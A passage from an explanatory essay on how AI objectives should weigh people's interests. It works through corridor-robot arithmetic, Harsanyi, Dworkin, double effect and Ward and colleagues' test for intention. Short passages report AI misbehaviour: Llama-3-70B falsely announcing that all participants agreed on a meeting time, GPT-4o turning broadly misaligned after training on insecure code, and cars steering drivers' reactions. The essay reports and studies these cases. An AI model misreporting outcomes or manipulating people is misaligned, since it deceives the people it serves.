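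The exception for people at risk is essential because conversations with them may be among those a model would most want to leave. In the Center for AI Safety's scores, a user in crisis scored −1.34, almost the same as a user making violent threats. A model that left whenever its own functional wellbeing was low enough would abandon both. For someone at risk of suicide, the loss could be thousands of points, and sparing Claude 20 points would not justify it even if Claude's welfare were certain. But some abusive users are also in crisis, and the exception protects them only if Claude notices that they are at risk.

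## Which people count, and which of their wishes

The weighted sum has so far included only one human, whoever the robot's points stand for. Suppose a nurse is hurrying towards the corridor door from the other side. If the robot holds the door for the person on crutches, it blocks the nurse, who loses 5 points. The other options don't affect the nurse. At w_H = 2 the robot holds the door, because S doesn't include the nurse's loss. If the designer adds a term for the nurse, also with a weight of 2, holding the door scores 8 − 10 = −2, pushing past scores 2 and waiting scores 4. The robot now waits, which no positive weights could make it do when the sum covered only two parties.

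### A fence around one agent's garden

A designer who adds a term for each person to a machine's objective still has to choose how much weight each term gets. In an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, three agents want to walk from the same starting point to an exit, and each loses a point per step. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if someone walks through it. Agent 1, the learner, gives itself and agent 3 a weight of 1 each.

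| Weight on agent 2 | What agent 1 does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Walks through the garden |
| 1 | Takes a longer path |
| 10 | Builds a fence at a cost of 50, which forces agent 3 onto the longer path too |

In unweighted points, the last choice, building the fence, makes the three agents together lose more than 50 to save 20. If the detour is d steps long, d must be less than 20, because agent 1 accepts the detour at a weight of 1. Without a fence, agent 3 would walk through the garden and agent 2 would lose another 20 points. The fence prevents that loss, but agent 1 loses 50 points and agent 3 loses d points. Ignoring any discount for delay, agent 1 builds the fence when 20 times agent 2's weight exceeds 50 + d, so the threshold weight is between 2.5 and 3.5.

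Agent 1 counts agent 3's extra steps in full, but agent 2's weight is large enough to outweigh them. The guarantee that comes with a higher weight covers only the party whose weight rises. Here agent 3 bears part of the burden of a favour to agent 2, whereas in the toy workshop the learner bore the burden of its own favours.

The researchers warn that designers could use such weights to systematically treat people unfairly. One of their alternatives is to reward the machine according to the worst-off agent. Their formula multiplies each agent's expected return by that agent's weight and takes the lowest result. This works as intended when returns are negative, because a large weight makes an agent look worse off, which leads the machine to help that agent. When returns are positive, a large weight makes the agent look better off, and the machine may ignore that agent.

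*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving more weight to the people expected to fare worst, so that a designer can't simply pick a favourite. But the person who minds footprints most may still have the lowest score and get the largest weight, so the rule depends on whether different people's scores are comparable.

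### Serving the user or everyone affected

A machine usually works for a particular person or organisation, which Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call the operator. A machine has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with the operator's, whatever harm it does to others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

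Their examples show how direct and social alignment can fail separately. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves out applicants' race to avoid bias. The program infers race from names, addresses and colleges, and makes biased choices anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system that is directly aligned but not socially aligned. It increases engagement on a social network, as he intended, but it also makes users much more politically polarised, and he leaves it running when he learns this.

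"The human" in a weighted sum could be someone the machine serves or an outsider. For a chatbot, she is usually the user, so a high w_H makes the chatbot more loyal to her and may be bad for everyone else. In the corridor example, she is an outsider on crutches and the delivery company is the operator, so a high w_H protects her from the company's robot.

Mark has no reason of his own to change his system, so Korinek and Balwit think social alignment generally needs outside intervention, through laws, social norms or markets. Ideally they would have a formula for the welfare of society as a whole, but they accept that nobody can obtain one in practice, so they settle for a partial ranking, which covers only some pairs of outcomes. For example, a society might agree that robots may not shove people, without agreeing how many seconds of delay a held door is worth.

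### Loyal robots and impartial robots

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines a household robot, Robbie, that acts only on the preferences of its owner, Harriet. She has arranged to meet the secretary-general on the evening of her wedding anniversary, so Robbie delays the secretary-general's plane to resolve the conflict. If Harriet cared about other people, she would not want this, and a loyal Robbie would not do it. If she doesn't care about them, Robbie might also steal money for her.

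Russell thinks making Harriet legally liable does not solve this, because it gives Robbie a reason to avoid detection. Laws also cannot cover everything. Robbie might jump queues whenever it can, or walk past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream doesn't melt. People seldom exploit every gap in the law, either because they understand the moral principles behind it or because they aren't clever enough to find the gaps. A capable machine might be clever enough to find them without understanding those principles.

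The opposite design counts everyone equally. In Russell's example, Harriet comes home hungry, and her robot, Robbie, tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and that it is leaving to help them. Russell objects that nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build it and it would help no one. He does not object that the design asks too much of Robbie, since in his view machines, unlike people, have no rights that limit what they must do for others. He suggests that Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, or that society could compensate her when it wants Robbie's help.

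In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that any extra weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. For example, if her points count five times as much as a stranger's, Robbie will make a stranger lose almost 5 points so that she gains 1. But Hanson thinks loyal robots would be tolerable if nearly everyone had one, because other people's robots would watch for cheating and act together to discourage it.

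That might protect people who own robots. But no robot is looking out for the person on crutches, and robots that can act together to stop cheats could also act together against people without robots. A side-constraint against shoving would protect her, but side-constraints cover only what somebody thought to prohibit. A robot that gives strangers no weight will obey that constraint and still walk past someone having a heart attack, so a robot probably also needs to give strangers some weight.

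### Assistants with several users

Some software assistants now have to serve several people at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, within rules about who can overrule whom and who may see what. Developers mostly train language models on conversations with a single user, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into one user's turn, each labelled with the sender's name. They tested 26 models on three kinds of office work.

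In one task, users gave a model instructions that sometimes conflicted. A chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asked to continue it, and the model was supposed to follow the more senior person. Nearly every model carried out instructions less accurately when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94% to 87%, and GLM-5.3's from 94% to 91%.

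In another task, the model guarded confidential information, such as salaries, while some users lied about being authorised to see it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, with a score of 99.9, but scored only 60.4 for helping people who had permission. GLM-5.3 did well on both, scoring 98.1 and 92.9. It was also the best at the third task, arranging a meeting that suited everyone who had to attend, but it failed about a fifth of the time. Llama-3-70B sometimes announced that everyone had agreed on a time even though one participant had said it was impossible.

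These results show that models often break explicit rules for handling several users. They provide little evidence of how a model would weigh people's interests when no rule applied, because Yang and colleagues fixed the weights in advance. In the first task they gave seniority absolute priority, though they stress that this was a feature of the test and that doing the same in a real office could reinforce existing inequalities of power. Everyone in these scenarios was also a simulated user. The model can take the engineer's wishes into account because she has sent it a message, but it has no message from a customer who would be harmed if she continued the project.

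### Wishes that others do badly

Counting more people also means counting all their wishes, including the nasty ones. At w_H = 2, holding the door scores 8 and pushing past scores 2. If we add a spectator with a weight of 1 who gets more than 6 points of enjoyment from watching the shove, the robot pushes past. Seven spectators who each get 1 point would have the same effect.

In 1977 Harsanyi argued that a utilitarian should ignore preferences that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He reasoned that we owe it to people to help satisfy their preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. On this view, if a spectator enjoys seeing people shoved, a robot should ignore that preference but still count him and his wishes for food and company.

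Russell, who quotes this argument, thinks designers could reasonably follow it with caution. He also thinks envy and pride are much more common than sadism. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his animals and a child, but said he was quite happy because his neighbour had lost more.

Envy has the same mathematical form as sadism. Suppose Bob's own well-being is b, Alice's is a, and he minds her lead over him at a rate e. His utility is

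b − e(a − b) = (1 + e)b − e·a,

so he gains whenever she loses, just as a sadist would. But the formula also fits someone with a fair complaint. The person on crutches might resent that robots hold doors for executives and shove her. Her utility then falls when an executive gets better treatment, and a designer who deleted every negative coefficient would delete her objection to injustice along with Bob's envy. To separate them, the designer needs a view about what people are entitled to, which the weighted sum does not supply.

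Harsanyi's theorem does not justify his exclusion of malicious preferences. Imagine two neighbours who each give their own well-being a weight of one and the other's a weight of minus two. A storm that costs each of them one point of well-being gives each a utility of −1 + 2 = 1, so both prefer the storm to a calm day. The Pareto principle, one of the theorem's three premises, therefore implies that the storm is better overall. If we leave out their malice, the storm is worse by two points in total. The exclusion may well be right, but it changes which preferences the Pareto principle applies to, and the reason for that change is moral.

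Harsanyi also wanted to disregard choices that people make rashly or in great excitement. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that this makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The worry about freedom applies to malice too, because somebody has to decide which wishes are malicious. It is easy to classify a spectator's pleasure in seeing people shoved, but much harder to classify a religious person's wish that others would stop sinning, since she may sincerely think she wishes them well.

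In 1977 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one will have oneself, from external preferences, about what others will have. He argued that a utilitarian calculation should exclude all external preferences, even the kind ones. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer then benefits from an admirer's preference as well as her own. If other people despise some group, its members lose in the same way. Dworkin thought that utilitarianism appeals to us largely because it treats people as equals, and that it stops doing so when someone's share depends on how much others like her.

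This line avoids sorting good motives from bad ones. H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that there was no double counting to prevent. The admirer and the swimmer are different people with one preference each, so ignoring the admirer's would mean failing to count him. On Hart's view, Dworkin needs a separate argument that people have no claim to a say in how others fare.

### A person who is fond of the robot

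Dworkin's worry seems justified in this corridor case. Suppose the person on crutches has grown fond of the robot, so that each point it gains is worth half a point to her. Her total utility is then u_H + 0.5·u_M. The table shows S at w_H = 1.5, first with only her own points in the human's term and then with her total utility.

| Option | Robot's utility | Her own points | Her total utility | S with her own points | S with her total utility |
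|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push past | 10 | −4 | 1 | 4 | 11.5 |
| Wait | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Hold the door | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 8 |

The robot holds the door if she isn't fond of it but pushes past her if she is, because her fondness makes the robot's points count twice in the sum, once in its own term and again, at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, in hers. This raises the robot's weight from the 1 the designer set to 1.75.

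She does not want this. Even counting the robot's interests, she ranks a held door first (4) and a shove last (1). If she had disliked or ignored the robot, it would have held the door for her. The designer could restore that result by raising w_H above 8/3 (about 2.67), but the right weight would then depend on how kind she is.

Russell notices the same effect between people. Suppose Alice cares only about herself, while Bob's utility is his own well-being plus half of Alice's. A robot that maximises the sum of their utilities gives her well-being a weight of 1.5 and his a weight of 1. If well-being is the logarithm of each person's share of some resource, Alice gets 60% and Bob gets 40%, so Bob ends up with less because he cares about Alice.

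In this example, Bob would want more than the robot leaves him, because his own total utility is highest when he keeps two thirds of the resource. Russell says instead that Bob would be at peace with the robot's division and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself. Bob's calculation already includes his affection for Alice, and the robot gives her more than he would because it also adds her own preference. The same holds for Russell's example of a father and his newborn daughter. A father who cares twice as much about his daughter as about himself would keep a third, but the robot would leave him a quarter.

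### Counting only what people want for themselves

The obvious repair is to include only the person's own points in the human's term, the part economists call felicity. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, replying to Harsanyi, argues for something close to this. He would ignore concern for others, whether altruistic or malicious, except for its effect on the person's own happiness.

In the corridor, that qualification changes what the robot does. If the person merely wishes the robot well, Ng would leave her wish out and the robot would hold the door. But if an early delivery makes her happier by 5 points, Ng would count that happiness as part of her welfare, and the robot would still push past her. Someone who cares only about total happiness can accept this, because two parties gain from the delivery. The same reasoning would also count the spectator's enjoyment, since he is happier when she falls.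 To exclude both her happiness about the delivery and his enjoyment of her fall, a designer needs Dworkin's reason, that nobody's treatment should depend on how others feel about her or how she feels about them.

The repair also needs information that behaviour doesn't provide. A robot could learn from the person's choices that her utilities for the three options are 1, 2 and 4, but not whether she is fond of the robot or just doesn't mind shoves very much. Russell mentions that people dispute whether anyone can neatly separate the two parts of a person's utility, and Dworkin accepted that personal and external preferences are often impossible to disentangle.

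Even if the designer could separate people's wishes for themselves from their wishes for others, a robot that counted only the first kind would ignore much of what people care about. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, points out that parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and that their own pleasure in helping is secondary. Leaving out a mother's concern for her son does him no harm if the robot's objective counts his own utility, but otherwise her concern may be the only part of the objective that protects him.

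Suppose the sum has no term for the nurse, but the person on crutches cares about him as much as she cares about herself. Her utility for a held door is now 3 − 5 = −2. At w_H = 2, holding the door scores 2 − 4 = −2, so the robot waits, as it did when the designer gave the nurse his own term. If the designer then removes her concern for others, the robot blocks his way again. Counting only self-regarding utility is therefore safe only when the sum includes everyone the machine affects. Designers will rarely meet that condition, because they do not know everyone a machine will affect, and some of those people, such as future generations, cannot report their preferences.

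The repair can also override a person's decision about herself. If she waves the robot through because it is carrying insulin to a patient, a robot that counts only her own points will still hold the door. A designer could instead treat her wave as permission rather than as points to add, so that the robot would push past only if she preferred that on balance. If each of the robot's points is worth f points to her, she prefers a shove to a held door only when f is above 7/8. With her total utility in the sum and w_H at 1.5, the robot starts pushing past when f is about 0.21. Between those two values, the robot would push past her even though she would say no if it asked.

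## Intended effects and side-effects

The person on crutches may also care why the robot treats her as it does. It might shove her to get her out of the doorway, or knock into her while squeezing past. If she loses 4 points either way, both actions count the same in the weighted sum.

An agent's end is what it ultimately acts to bring about, and a means is something it brings about because that leads to the end. Ends and means are both intended effects. Any other effect is a side-effect, and a side-effect that the agent did not foresee is an accident. Suppose the robot's end is an early delivery. If it pushes the person aside, getting her out of the doorway is a means. Her sore arm is a side-effect because it doesn't help the robot deliver the parcel early, and it is a foreseen side-effect if the robot predicted it. If a wheel slips and the robot rolls into her, the collision is an accident.

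Suppose one car edges into a busy lane so that the driver behind will brake and leave a gap. Another overtakes a lorry, and the driver behind happens to brake, which makes no difference to the car. If each manoeuvre gives the car 10 points and the driver −4, both score 10 − 4w_H, which is 5.2 at w_H = 1.2. A machine that maximises S therefore has no basis for choosing between them at any weight, although only the first car needs the driver to brake.

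Accidents affect S only through the machine's predictions, so a planner that has never considered slipping wheels subtracts nothing for them.

### A test for intention

Researchers still have no agreed definition of intention for machines. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown called the attempt to define it "the road to hell".

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition of intention that gives clear answers in most cases. An agent intends an effect of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action was guaranteed to have the same effect. For example, Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

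In one example of a side-effect, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to him, an intact garage is worth 4, and he does not care about the car. Burning the garage scores 10 and leaving it alone scores 4.

- If Bob would get the payout without a fire, leaving the garage alone scores 14, so he would not burn it. He intends to collect the payout.
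- If Alice's car would be a wreck without a fire, leaving the garage alone still scores 4, so he would burn it anyway. The loss of her car is a side-effect.

In symbols, an agent that takes action a intends outcome o if there is an alternative a′ for which

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with o fixed as a would have made it].

Here U is whatever the agent maximises, which for the corridor robot is S. The test also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee arrives.

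Ward and colleagues refine the definition because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and she would keep the money if she could get only one of these. The refined definition lets an agent intend a set of effects, provided that no smaller set would pass the test. The newsletter that the charity starts sending her is not intended, because the set passes without it.

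Chance raises another difficulty. A video app scores a point whenever a user watches, whether because it showed her something addictive or because she fell asleep with it running. The app intends only the viewing that it can affect. An earlier definition, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, wrongly implies that if a sleeping viewer is the best possible outcome for the app, the app intends her to watch only when she falls asleep.

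Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis does not intend this death, because he does not know who the pedestrian is.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an effect only if a causal chain runs from its decision to the effect and from the effect to its utility. When w_H is 0, an effect on the person is on such a chain only if it helps or hinders the robot in some other way. A positive w_H puts her welfare on such a chain, so the robot can intend to benefit her. It also gives the robot a motive to change what she wants, as when it talked her into enjoying shoves.

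The definition captures what lawyers call direct intent. Some legal standards also treat side-effects that are almost certain as intended. Under these standards, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers, even if he would be glad to learn that they survived. So calling the loss of Alice's car a side-effect does not clear Bob of responsibility for it.

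### Why the robot holds the door

At w_H = 1.2, the robot holds the door because that scores 5.6, compared with 5.2 for pushing past and 4 for waiting. If holding the door no longer helped the person, it would score only 2 and the robot would push past, so the robot intends to benefit her. Ward and colleagues' test leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the door opens automatically for her, so that she gets her 3 points whatever the robot does. Waiting then scores 4 + 1.2 × 3 = 7.6, which is better than holding the door, so the robot would not hold it.

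But pushing past her scores even higher if the door is automatic. She loses 4 points from the shove and gains 3 from the door, so S is 10 − 1.2 = 8.8. The robot that held the door for her sake would shove her once she no longer needed its help.

Robots can also help her for other reasons, or by accident. A robot with w_H = 0 might go through the doorway while she is standing clear of it, and the door might happen to stay open behind it. Another robot, also with w_H = 0, might hold the door because the people it helps give it good ratings, and a good rating brings it more work, which is worth 9 points to it.

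| Robot | What it does | If this no longer helped her | If a good rating was certain | Her benefit is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_H = 1.2 | Holds the door (5.6) | Pushes past (5.2 against 2) | Holds the door | An end |
| w_H = 0, door stays open behind it | Goes through (10) | Goes through | Goes through | A side-effect |
| w_H = 0, good rating worth 9 | Holds the door (2 + 9 = 11) | Pushes past (10 against 2) | Pushes past (19 against 11) | A means |

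The robot that seeks ratings does intend to benefit her, but only as a means to a good rating. Someone watching the corridor could not tell it from the robot with w_H = 1.2 until a visitor came along who could not rate it. The robot that seeks ratings would push past this visitor, while the robot with w_H = 1.2 would hold the door.

### Cars that plan through other drivers

Self-driving cars traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and kept out of their way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) instead had their car predict how a driver would react to each of its possible plans and choose the plan with the best outcome given that reaction. They modeled the driver as maximizing her own reward function, which they learned from recorded driving.

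The program improves a plan by small adjustments. If R is the car's reward, x its movement and y the driver's reaction, the effect of an adjustment is

dR/dx = ∂R/∂x + (∂R/∂y)·(dy/dx).

The product at the end is what the car gains through the driver's reaction, and it matches the causal chain that an intended effect requires. An engineer could delete this product, so that the car plans as if her behaviour were fixed, and see which manoeuvres disappear. If the car then stops cutting in front of people, it had been doing so to make them react.

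Ten people drove alongside the car in a simulator. In one scenario, the researchers added a penalty to the car's reward that grew with the square of the human's speed. The car pulled in front of people, and they drove significantly more slowly than when it was rewarded only for ordinary driving (p < 0.0001). Slowing the driver was one of the car's ends, because the researchers had written it into the reward. The planner also merged in front of a simulated driver when its only goal was to reach its destination sooner. If the plan depended on her braking, her braking was a means.

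A machine can use a person's reaction without harming her. At a crossroads, the car learned to back up slightly so that the human would go first, and significantly more people did. Dorsa Sadigh, in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), says that cars that influence drivers are more efficient and in many settings safer. Human drivers also influence one another, and a car that never expected anyone to make room might wait a long time to join a motorway.

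The influence may not last. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports experiments in which cars tried to slow people down over repeated encounters. Participants first practised until they drove expertly, so that later improvement would not just reflect better driving. Those driving in person got significantly further along the road in their last encounter than in their first, because they had learned to anticipate and avoid the car. Online participants learned to ignore it. The researchers conclude that robots need a different method to control their influence over the long term. A method that kept the influence strong would also take away a defence that drivers had found for themselves.

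Altruistic cars also use people as means. Toghi and colleagues, whose cars give weight to other vehicles' rewards, illustrate their approach with two cars that move into formation to slow one human driver so that another can reach an exit. The slowed driver gains nothing. Giving human drivers in general more weight could make such manoeuvres more common, since the driver who reaches the exit may gain more than the slowed driver loses.

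### Whether it is worse to use someone

According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side-effect of pursuing a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The good must also be important enough to justify the harm. In the usual example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians nearby, and another kills the same number of civilians to demoralise the enemy. Many people think that only the attack on the factory could be justified. By the same reasoning, the edging car's action is harder to justify than the overtaking car's, even though the two have the same S.

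Philippa Foot took the doctrine seriously in 1967 but found a case that it handles badly. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but this releases fumes that will kill another patient, who cannot be moved. His death does not help save the five, so it is a side-effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot concluded that the difference between harming people and failing to help them mattered more than the difference between intended effects and side-effects. On her view, a robot that injures the person on crutches to deliver a parcel sooner wrongs her, whether the injury was a means of clearing its path or a side-effect of passing her.

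Applying the doctrine also requires working out what an agent intends, which is difficult. At w_H = 1, the robot pushes past her for a score of 6. If she were certain to get out of the doorway unhurt while the robot waited, it could roll through without pushing her and score 10, so it intends to move her. If she were certain to be hurt while the robot waited, waiting would score 4 − 4 = 0 and the robot would still push, so it does not intend to hurt her. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a pilot who attacks civilians has the same excuse, because he only needs them to seem dead until the war is over. If such excuses work, the doctrine forbids very little.

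Many formal theories imply that someone who intends one thing also intends whatever is logically equivalent to it, or whatever she knows to be equivalent. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that this is too strong and offers a logic that takes account of what a decision is about. Such a logic can help to describe a robot that shoves someone, intending to move her but not to hurt her. It does not settle whether the lack of intent to hurt her makes the shove any more acceptable.

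In 1989, Warren Quinn proposed a version of the doctrine that applies when an agent deliberately involves someone in its plan in order to benefit from her involvement, and she is harmed as a result, even if the agent does not intend the harm itself. This covers both the shove and the edging car. Quinn also thought it was worse to take advantage of someone's presence than to remove her as an obstacle. The robot was removing an obstacle, since its task would have been easier in an empty corridor. A car that made a driver brake so that her vehicle would shield it from the traffic behind would be worse on his view, because its plan depends on her being there.

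Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that we must never treat people merely as means. Everyone who buys bread uses the baker as a means, but not merely as a means, because the baker has agreed to it. On one common reading, the test is whether the other person could consent to the way she is treated. A driver might well accept a convention that cars take turns edging in, but she could not consent to a bluff in which a car acts as if it is about to pull out, because the bluff works only if she does not know about it.

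Derek Parfit objected that someone can have the wrong attitude without doing anything wrong. He imagined a gangster who regards the person selling him coffee as a mere means. The gangster would rob her if it were worth the trouble, but he pays for his coffee. The robot that holds doors for good ratings resembles this gangster. The person on crutches has no complaint about how it treated her, but she has good reason not to rely on it.

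Judith Jarvis Thomson went further and denied that intentions settle whether an act is permissible. In a 1991 article, she imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a weapons factory next to a children's hospital. She thought it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend. He needs to know about the factory and the hospital. T. M. Scanlon argued in 2008 that intentions mostly affect what an act means and how much we should blame the agent. Intentions can also help predict what the agent will do next, which may explain why they seem to matter more than they do.

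If Thomson and Scanlon are right, a shove is equally wrong whichever way it came about, and a delivery robot probably means nothing by it. But the link between intentions and later behaviour still matters a great deal with machines. If the driver does not brake, the edging car has a reason to edge further, while the overtaking car has no reason to do anything about her. Thomas Nagel similarly argued that a person who aims at a harm adjusts what he does to make sure it happens.

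A designer also differs from Thomson's pilot in that she is choosing how a car will behave in thousands of encounters, so she should consider what it would do if a driver refused to brake. In principle, she could account for this by adding up S over all those encounters, including the ones with stubborn drivers. But she will test only some of them, and she can use what the car intends to decide where to look for the rest.

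### Building responsibility into the utilities

Some researchers would rather change the utilities than add a separate rule about intentions. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes a hypothetical robot nanny that gets 0.5 for a rescued child and −0.2 for a child in the water. If the robot adds these utilities, it gets 0.3 for pushing a child into a lake and pulling the child out, and 0 for leaving the child alone.

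One proposal is to score a whole sequence of situations instead of each one separately. Averaging the scores does not distinguish a robot that rescues a child it finds in the water from one that then pushes the child back in and rescues the child again, since both average 0.15. A "blame" rule does distinguish them. It counts only the bad situations after the starting one, so a single rescue scores 0, and a rescue followed by a push and another rescue scores −0.1.

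This rule removes the motive for pushing children into lakes, but it does not measure responsibility. It depends only on the sequence of situations, so the robot also gets −0.1 if the child jumps back in. A rescue earns the robot nothing, but it still has a reason to carry one out, because going home and leaving the child in the water scores −0.15. Yun and colleagues list nine properties such a rule might have, and none of their three rules has them all. They say intentionality is perhaps the most important idea a better rule would have to include.

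A designer could include this distinction by subtracting a penalty k whenever a machine harms someone as a means. At w_H = 1.2, the edging car would then score 5.2 − k and the overtaking car 5.2. The designer would have to choose k, and Thomson would presumably set it at zero. The penalty would also favour plans that cause the same harm as a side-effect. A car might learn to overtake so closely that other drivers brake, and then take the gap, with their braking counted as a side-effect.

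### What a trained machine is aiming at

These calculations assume a machine that calculates S for each option and picks the one with the highest score. Many machines instead learn from rewards, and a robot trained with S as its reward may not end up aiming at S.

In a well-known example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. By Ward and colleagues' test, getting the coin was not, by itself, the agent's reason for running to the end, because placing the coin directly in front of the agent did not change what it did. Agents trained with coins in many different places did go for the coin.

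A corridor robot could go wrong in the same way. If everyone it met in training wanted to go through the door, it might learn to hold doors rather than to help people. It would then hold the door for someone who had only stopped to rest, even though this didn't help her and S would favour pushing past.

The test of the CoinRun agent uses a behavioural version of the definition. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the machine changes its behaviour, so they do not need to know its utilities. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with their main definition if the machine always adapts optimally to such changes and switches plans only when it strictly gains.

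In one test of GPT-4, a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, and the model told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. This is evidence that the model had intended to get him to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept going when he said "apple" instead.

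In a third case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. It seems more likely that naming the explosive alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this problem is hard to avoid. Changing the prompt easily changes what a language model believes, and models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A researcher who guarantees an outcome in the prompt may therefore also change the model's other beliefs or the role it plays.

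Some trained agents have no model of the world and have only learned which actions tend to bring reward. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that they can still intend outcomes, because their reward functions give them something like an attitude towards those outcomes. It suggests testing for disappointment, which might appear as a drop in the agent's estimate of future reward when an outcome fails to occur.

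*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead applies Ward and colleagues' definition to a system's design, so that an outcome counts as intentional if the designers built the system that way in order to cause it. By that standard, regardless of what happened inside the car's program, slowing drivers down was intentional in the simulator study because the researchers had put a penalty on the drivers' speed.

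Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose grading machines by how much they behave like intentional agents. An evaluator scores purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence from 0 to 4 and averages the scores, and a higher average calls for closer human oversight. Nobody has validated the scale yet. It measures the extent to which a machine has intentions at all, so it would not distinguish the edging car from the overtaking one. Chiappetta and Mahari also suggest that developers could limit a machine's foresight by limiting how far ahead it plans. That could be worse for the person on crutches, because a robot that cannot foresee her fall cannot avoid causing it, even though it cannot intend it.

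A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues shows that training a model on one task can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. A model trained on the same flawed code also gave no such answers when the users in its training examples had asked for the code for a computer security class. The difference therefore came from the apparent reason for writing the code.

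## Penalising harm without rewarding benefit

A weighted sum also treats harming someone and failing to help her as the same kind of thing. If the robot shoves the person on crutches instead of waiting, she loses 4 points. If it waits instead of holding the door, she misses out on 3. Each point lowers the sum by w_H in both cases, yet most people would say that only the shove wrongs her.

A designer can build this distinction into the objective by counting only her losses:

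u_M + w·min(0, u_H − b)

Here b is her utility in the baseline, the situation from which the designer measures harm. The expression min(0, u_H − b) is negative if she ends up below the baseline and zero otherwise. The robot's objective therefore falls by w for each point she ends up below the baseline, and does not rise if she ends up above it.

When b is 0, pushing past scores 10 − 4w, waiting scores 4 and holding the door scores 2. The robot therefore waits if w is above 1.5. Under the plain sum, no positive weights could make it wait.

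The plain sum also rewards help that nobody asked for. At w_H = 2, a held door is worth 6 points, so the robot would accept almost 6 points of delay to hold one for a stranger. If the stranger would rather manage alone, the robot has delayed a parcel and annoyed someone. A robot that only penalises harm avoids that risk, but it doesn't help anyone either. Like a robot bound only by side-constraints, it would roll past someone having a heart attack, however large w_H is.

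In their experiment with the doll, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried a reward that penalised harm but gave no credit for benefit, with each agent's prospects at the start as the baseline. The agent with this reward left the doll where it was, because moving it would have given one of the others a longer walk. If a reward ignores gains, anyone who does well under the present arrangement nearly has a veto over changing it.

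### Courteous cars

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, applied the idea to driving. They were worried that cars which predict people's reactions were learning to cut them off. Their car minimises

C_self + λ_c·max{0, C_H − C_alt}

where C_self is the car's own cost, C_H is the human driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is what her cost would have been in an alternative situation. This is the corridor formula written in costs, with λ_c as the weight w.

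Sun and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring benefits. The first is that a car penalised for all of the driver's costs, including those it did not cause, may become too cautious. But a cost that the car cannot affect is the same whatever it does, so it changes no decision. The harm-only term instead removes the car's motive to reduce costs that somebody else caused. The second reason is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. That supports giving losses a higher weight, but people still care about gains.

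They tried three alternatives as the baseline:

- The robot car is absent, and the driver does as well as she can on an empty road.
- The robot car is fully helpful, and moves in whatever way is best for her.
- The robot car carries on as before, for example by keeping its speed, and she adapts.

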